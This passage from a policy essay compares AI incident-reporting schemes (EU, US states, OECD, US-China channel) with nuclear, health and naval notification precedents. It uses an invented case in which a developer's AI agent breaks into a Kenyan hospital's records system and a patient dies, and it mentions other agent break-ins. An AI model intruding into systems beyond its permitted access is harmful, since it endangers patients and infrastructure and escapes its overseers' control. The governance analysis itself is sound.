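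A government may also fear that rivals will exploit the information it shares. Chinese rules require companies to tell the industry ministry about flaws in their products within two days, and restrict what anyone can tell foreign organisations before the flaws are public. In 2021, according to Chinese press reports, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had told the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used piece of software, about a severe flaw without promptly telling the ministry. American agencies can keep some software flaws secret for their own use. Both governments therefore have reasons to hold back the technical details that would make a warning useful.

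Classification can stop a report from reaching even a friendly country. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for compulsory reporting aimed at threats to national security. Security agencies would take such reports seriously, but they might also classify them. If American officials classified the report on the Porto break-in, they could not simply forward it to Portugal's water regulator, whose staff might not have security clearance. They would normally also need permission from any third country that had supplied part of the report.

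Intelligence agencies often deal with this by writing a second version that leaves out sensitive sources and methods, so they can share the substance more widely. AI authorities could do the same when a report first arrives. The Portuguese version would need only the time of the break-in, the addresses the agent used and the advice to change the password.

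## What AI reporting has borrowed from nuclear, health and naval practice, and what is missing

Even after American officials have removed the secrets from a report, it reaches a country such as Portugal only if one of them decides to send it. Under the nuclear convention and the health regulations, sharing is mandatory once an event meets their conditions. The AI schemes have similar triggers and deadlines, but mostly lack the duty to warn other countries.

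### The features compared

The table is based on published rules and statements. "Partly" means a feature is weak, vague or limited to some cases. The nuclear column covers the whole system, including the INES severity scale and related conventions.

| Feature | Nuclear | Health | Naval | OECD framework and monitor | Hiroshima reports | EU | US states | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
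| Defined trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clock | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Named focal point | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Duty to tell affected states | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Central body | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Use of unofficial sources | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
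| Severity scale | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Offer of help | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Regular review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The network of AI safety institutes would get a "no" in every row. The Paris Call, Singapore's pilot and the UN Secretary-General's call don't yet have enough rules to compare.

The EU comes closest to a full system, with at least part of every feature except an offer of help. The American states set reporting triggers and deadlines for companies but create no reporting duty between governments, and the US-China channel is roughly the reverse.

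None of the AI schemes offers help to a country hit by an incident. In 1986, states adopted two nuclear conventions, one on notification and one on assistance, and the IAEA's *Nuclear safety conventions* describes them together as the basis of the international emergency framework. After an AI incident, a country might need engineers who can work out what an agent changed and restore the damaged system. The institutes have such engineers, so this gap may be one of the easier ones to fill.

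Emergency exercises are also missing. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, notes that such exercises are mandatory and routine in aviation and nuclear safety. By contrast, many organisations have never tested their plans for AI incidents.

A severity scale for AI would be harder to design than INES. Gomez and colleagues tried a five-level scale on ten cases. The large number of sexualised images generated by Grok and the psychological harm linked to chatbots both reached only level 3 in any category, although regulators clearly treated such harm as severe. The scale's descriptions did not fit distress or loss of dignity well, and the scale had no way to combine moderate scores across several categories.

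### Documented borrowing and resemblance

The OECD built its reporting form from AI databases and its own earlier tools, so any similarity between its severity levels and those of INES is probably a coincidence.

The EU's deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days are almost certainly modelled on its medical device law, which gives manufacturers 2 days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The 2025 expert report that shaped California's SB 53 recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine. The reporting provisions of the EU AI Act and SB 53 do not cite the nuclear convention, the health regulations or the naval agreement.

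These origins help explain the gaps in the table. Product safety law mainly governs what a manufacturer tells its regulator, so it provides definitions of harm and deadlines for companies, but much less on governments' obligations to each other.

The US-China channel resembles a Cold War hotline, and the headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* makes the comparison. But the American and Chinese statements quoted in the article refer only to a "bilateral communication channel" and don't cite any precedent.

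Clear borrowing is easier to find in researchers' proposals. Gomez and colleagues based their triggers for warnings before any harm on the health regulations' list of diseases that states must always report. They based their rule for grouping small incidents on EU financial regulation. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) justifies its proposal for rapid reporting by pointing to American rules on nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research.

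Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, appeal more loosely to the governance of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). The experts at the London meeting saw little sign that such appeals had changed practice. According to The Future Society, nobody has systematically applied the lessons of other dangerous industries to AI governance.

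### Proposals modelled on the precedents

The naval agreement inspired the most developed proposal. In a 2021 CNAS paper, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre outlined an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military drones, ships and other machines that act without direct human control. States would agree on how such machines should behave near each other's forces, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult after incidents, perhaps over a hotline. Ideally, the rules would be self-enforcing, because a state that broke them would mostly hurt itself.

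A collision over the Black Sea in March 2023 showed why the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement needs an update. A Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Predator drone, flew in front of it and then struck it, destroying the drone. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that these manoeuvres would have broken the agreement if the American aircraft had been crewed.

Work on the agreement has been slow. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to test whether the agreement was feasible, and an expert workshop. One workshop participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. In a follow-up study, CNAS (2024) examined which declarations a state could usefully make by itself before a full set of rules existed. Even a finished agreement would not cover most of the breaches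 of 2026, because it is about military machines.

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) bases its proposal on two other Cold War agreements. The 1963 hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet embassy in Washington had to hand urgent messages to a telegraph runner. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and to warn of planned missile launches. Ruhl's AI version would cover accidents, and could also require notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. Such notice would be much harder to negotiate than accident reporting, because planned training runs are commercial secrets, while both sides want to avoid accidents.

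Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. By contrast, Elmgren and Koh (2026) write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Beijing did not answer American calls after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after the Hainan collision in 2001. The separate line between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is far too slow when an AI agent is already inside a port's control system.

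Elmgren and Koh propose a channel, based on nuclear, cyber and public health experience, that would avoid these problems. Civilian agencies would run it, because disputes between countries often disrupt military contacts first. Staff would exchange routine messages to keep the channel working. On the American side, the State Department could lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy. The channel would copy the nuclear system's arrangements, but they would be voluntary rather than legally required.

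*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, 2026) adds agreed definitions and a review after each incident. Its model is the 1998 maritime consultation agreement. Although that agreement did nothing to resolve the Hainan crisis, Godek and Elmgren value it because it shows that the two governments can keep a narrow dialogue going if they meet regularly and both see some benefit.

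The closest proposal to an early-notification convention for AI comes from a Chinese-led project. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a UN platform mandated by the General Assembly, and suggests that conventions could gradually create duties for member states. It cites the 1986 nuclear convention as a model for sharing information about risks across borders, the health regulations for emergency response, and INES for classifying risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the project, so the idea has some support outside China. The proposal does not include a draft treaty, and no government appears to have published one.

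### A hospital failure in Kenya

An invented case shows what the missing duty would change. A frontier developer in California runs an agent on rented servers in Ireland. At 9 a.m. Kenyan time on a Monday, the agent breaks into a Kisumu hospital's records system and disables it. On Tuesday a patient dies because her doctors can't look up her allergies. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday in California, which is 8 p.m. in Kenya, the developer's staff discover what their agent has done.

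These are the main duties under the rules in force in December 2026:

| Who tells whom | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital tells Kenya's cybercrime committee | Tuesday | Any attack or intrusion |
| Hospital tells Kenya's data protection commissioner | Thursday | Someone has accessed personal data, with a real risk of harm |
| Developer tells an appropriate authority, possibly in Kenya | Thursday | A critical safety incident that still threatens lives |
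| Developer tells the EU's AI Office | The next Monday | The model is on the EU market, the developer has signed the Code of Practice, and the breach is serious |
| Developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services | Thursday, 15 days after the discovery | The death resulted from a loss of control |
| California, Washington, Dublin or the AI Office tells Kenya | None | No duty |

Kenyan authorities would know by Tuesday that someone had attacked a hospital, but not who. The developer's lawyers' interpretation of "loss of control" would determine whether California authorities were told at all. The new laws in New York and Illinois will bring the reporting deadline forward to about Saturday for companies they cover, but won't require anyone to tell Kenya.

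Ireland hosts the servers but is otherwise barely involved. The AI Act does not require the data centre's owner to report what a customer's agent did, so Irish officials might never hear of it. Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, so an engineer in California or Brussels could call a colleague in Nairobi as a favour.

Under nuclear-style rules, the United States would have to warn Kenya. The 1986 convention covers a state's own activities and those of companies under its jurisdiction, so the duty would apply because of where the developer is located. Ireland might share the duty because of the servers. The US government would first have to learn of the incident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* notes that American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. Under a similar rule for AI,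 the developer would report by Thursday morning in California, and the US government would then have to warn Kenya "forthwith". By Thursday night or soon after, Kenyan officials would know whose agent it was and which servers to block, and they could ask for help.

Health-style rules would instead place the duty to notify on the country where the event happens. If Kenyan officials heard about the failure at once, they would have until Wednesday morning to assess it and until Thursday morning to notify a central body. The disabled hospital is serious and unusual, so officials could already answer yes to two of the assessment questions. They wouldn't need to know that AI was involved. The central body could compare the report with others, perhaps from a clinic in Peru with the same fault, and ask the US or Irish government to verify what it had heard. That government would have 24 hours to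 give a first reply.

Naval-style rules would help Kenya least after the event. They would apply only if Kenya and the United States had signed an agreement that covered private companies, and the 1972 naval agreement governs its signatories' own forces. An American official would then give the Kenyan embassy an account, with no deadline, and the two sides would discuss it at their next annual meeting. Rules for prevention could be much more valuable, since a requirement that agents under test have no route to live hospital networks might have kept the patient alive.

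Health-style rules make the country that sees the damage report it, so they work even if the developer never notices anything. Under nuclear-style rules, the duty falls on the country whose company caused the damage, which gets an affected country such as Kenya an explanation. An AI agreement could sensibly include both duties.

### Where the precedents fit badly

Some critics reject the comparison with nuclear governance altogether. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues this partly on the grounds that nuclear risks were known and measurable. It also discusses the IAEA's inspections, which check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Passing on a warning after an accident is much simpler, and an AI body could do it without inspecting anyone.

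A more awkward difference is that outsiders may be unable to detect an AI incident. Swedish instruments picked up Chernobyl's radiation within days, but an agent that misbehaves inside its developer's own network may leave no trace outside it. A state could keep quiet about the failure with little fear that a neighbour would find out. Even when an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the victim may see only an unknown intruder, as the RubyGems team did.

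Horowitz and Scharre give a partial answer in the CNAS paper when they note that other states can observe how an autonomous system behaves, even if they can't inspect its code. Public health practice provides another, since WHO works from rumours about infections that nobody can see from abroad. Both approaches work well for agents that enter other people's systems, because the victims have logs, but they help little with a near miss inside a laboratory.

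Developers cannot see some AI harms. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado mention state influence campaigns that intelligence agencies and journalists found, but that left no signal in any developer's systems. A central body that relied only on developers would miss such campaigns, so the health system's use of unofficial sources may be the feature most worth copying.

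Private companies also hold most of the facts about AI failures. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" to describe how developers can see a danger early but have the least reason to report it. The information can be scattered among companies too. According to The Future Society, contracts typically stop a developer and its business customers from seeing each other's data, so neither can tell whether a fault came from the model or from the customer's setup.

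People who favour the analogy can reply that private companies also run nuclear plants, including Fukushima Daiichi at the time of the accident. Governments required operators to report to them, and promised to pass the information on to each other. Reporting can also differ by type of operator. Wei and Heim note that the IAEA runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. This is a good reply, but it makes any treaty depend on domestic law. Without a clear federal duty on AI companies to report, the United States could sign an AI convention in good faith and have no reports to pass on.

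The cause of an AI incident may stay unclear for weeks. The first question in Gomez and colleagues' framework is whether AI was a causal factor, and the hospital in Kisumu couldn't answer it on Monday. The health regulations avoid this problem by basing the duty to report on an event's effects, so China's duty to report the pneumonia in Wuhan did not depend on identifying the virus. They also apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, which is one reason Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria. An AI agreement could likewise cover any unusual, serious failure of an important computer system, whatever the cause. Officials would then receive many reports of ordinary cyberattacks, but that may be acceptable if it keeps them from missing the first hours of an AI incident.

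Whether an incident was deliberate matters more between rivals. Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts by states from their channel, which is reasonable as long as it still accepts reports of unexplained events, such as the fictional break-in at Ningbo.

Secrecy may be the hardest problem. A nuclear notice gives a plume's height and the wind direction, which would not help a rival build a reactor, but an account of how an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems could help both rivals and criminals. The usual reply is that warnings can be short. Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and exclude intelligence. The American and Soviet navies shared signals for years even while spying on each other.

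The CNAS paper also gives a less encouraging example, the old rules of naval warfare that protected the crews of merchant ships. A submarine could follow these rules only by surfacing, which put it in danger, and they collapsed in the First World War. States will probably keep a promise to share the addresses and stolen passwords that an agent used, because they lose little by doing so. A promise to explain how a secret model found a previously unknown flaw would be much harder to keep.

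All three precedents also deal mainly with events that have a beginning, which some harm from AI lacks. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A government would have no particular day on which to notify its neighbours of this. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate instead, as banks do with fraud losses. Health officials already track seasonal flu in much the same way, so the health precedent still applies here, but developers would first have to agree on what to count.

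### Preparing before a crisis

AI may get a notification agreement only after a disaster, as nuclear power did. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. But a crisis may not be enough. The newsletter The Option Space looked at cases including Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, and found that agreements were more likely when a capable institution already existed and the cause of the harm was clear.

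Chernobyl met both conditions. The IAEA was almost thirty years old, and in 1985 it had published guidelines on which nuclear events states should report to each other. States had largely ignored these guidelines, but they gave negotiators a text to work from after the accident. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, but it does have the OECD's form and several proposals for a trigger. Governments could turn these into a draft now, while they have time to negotiate the wording.
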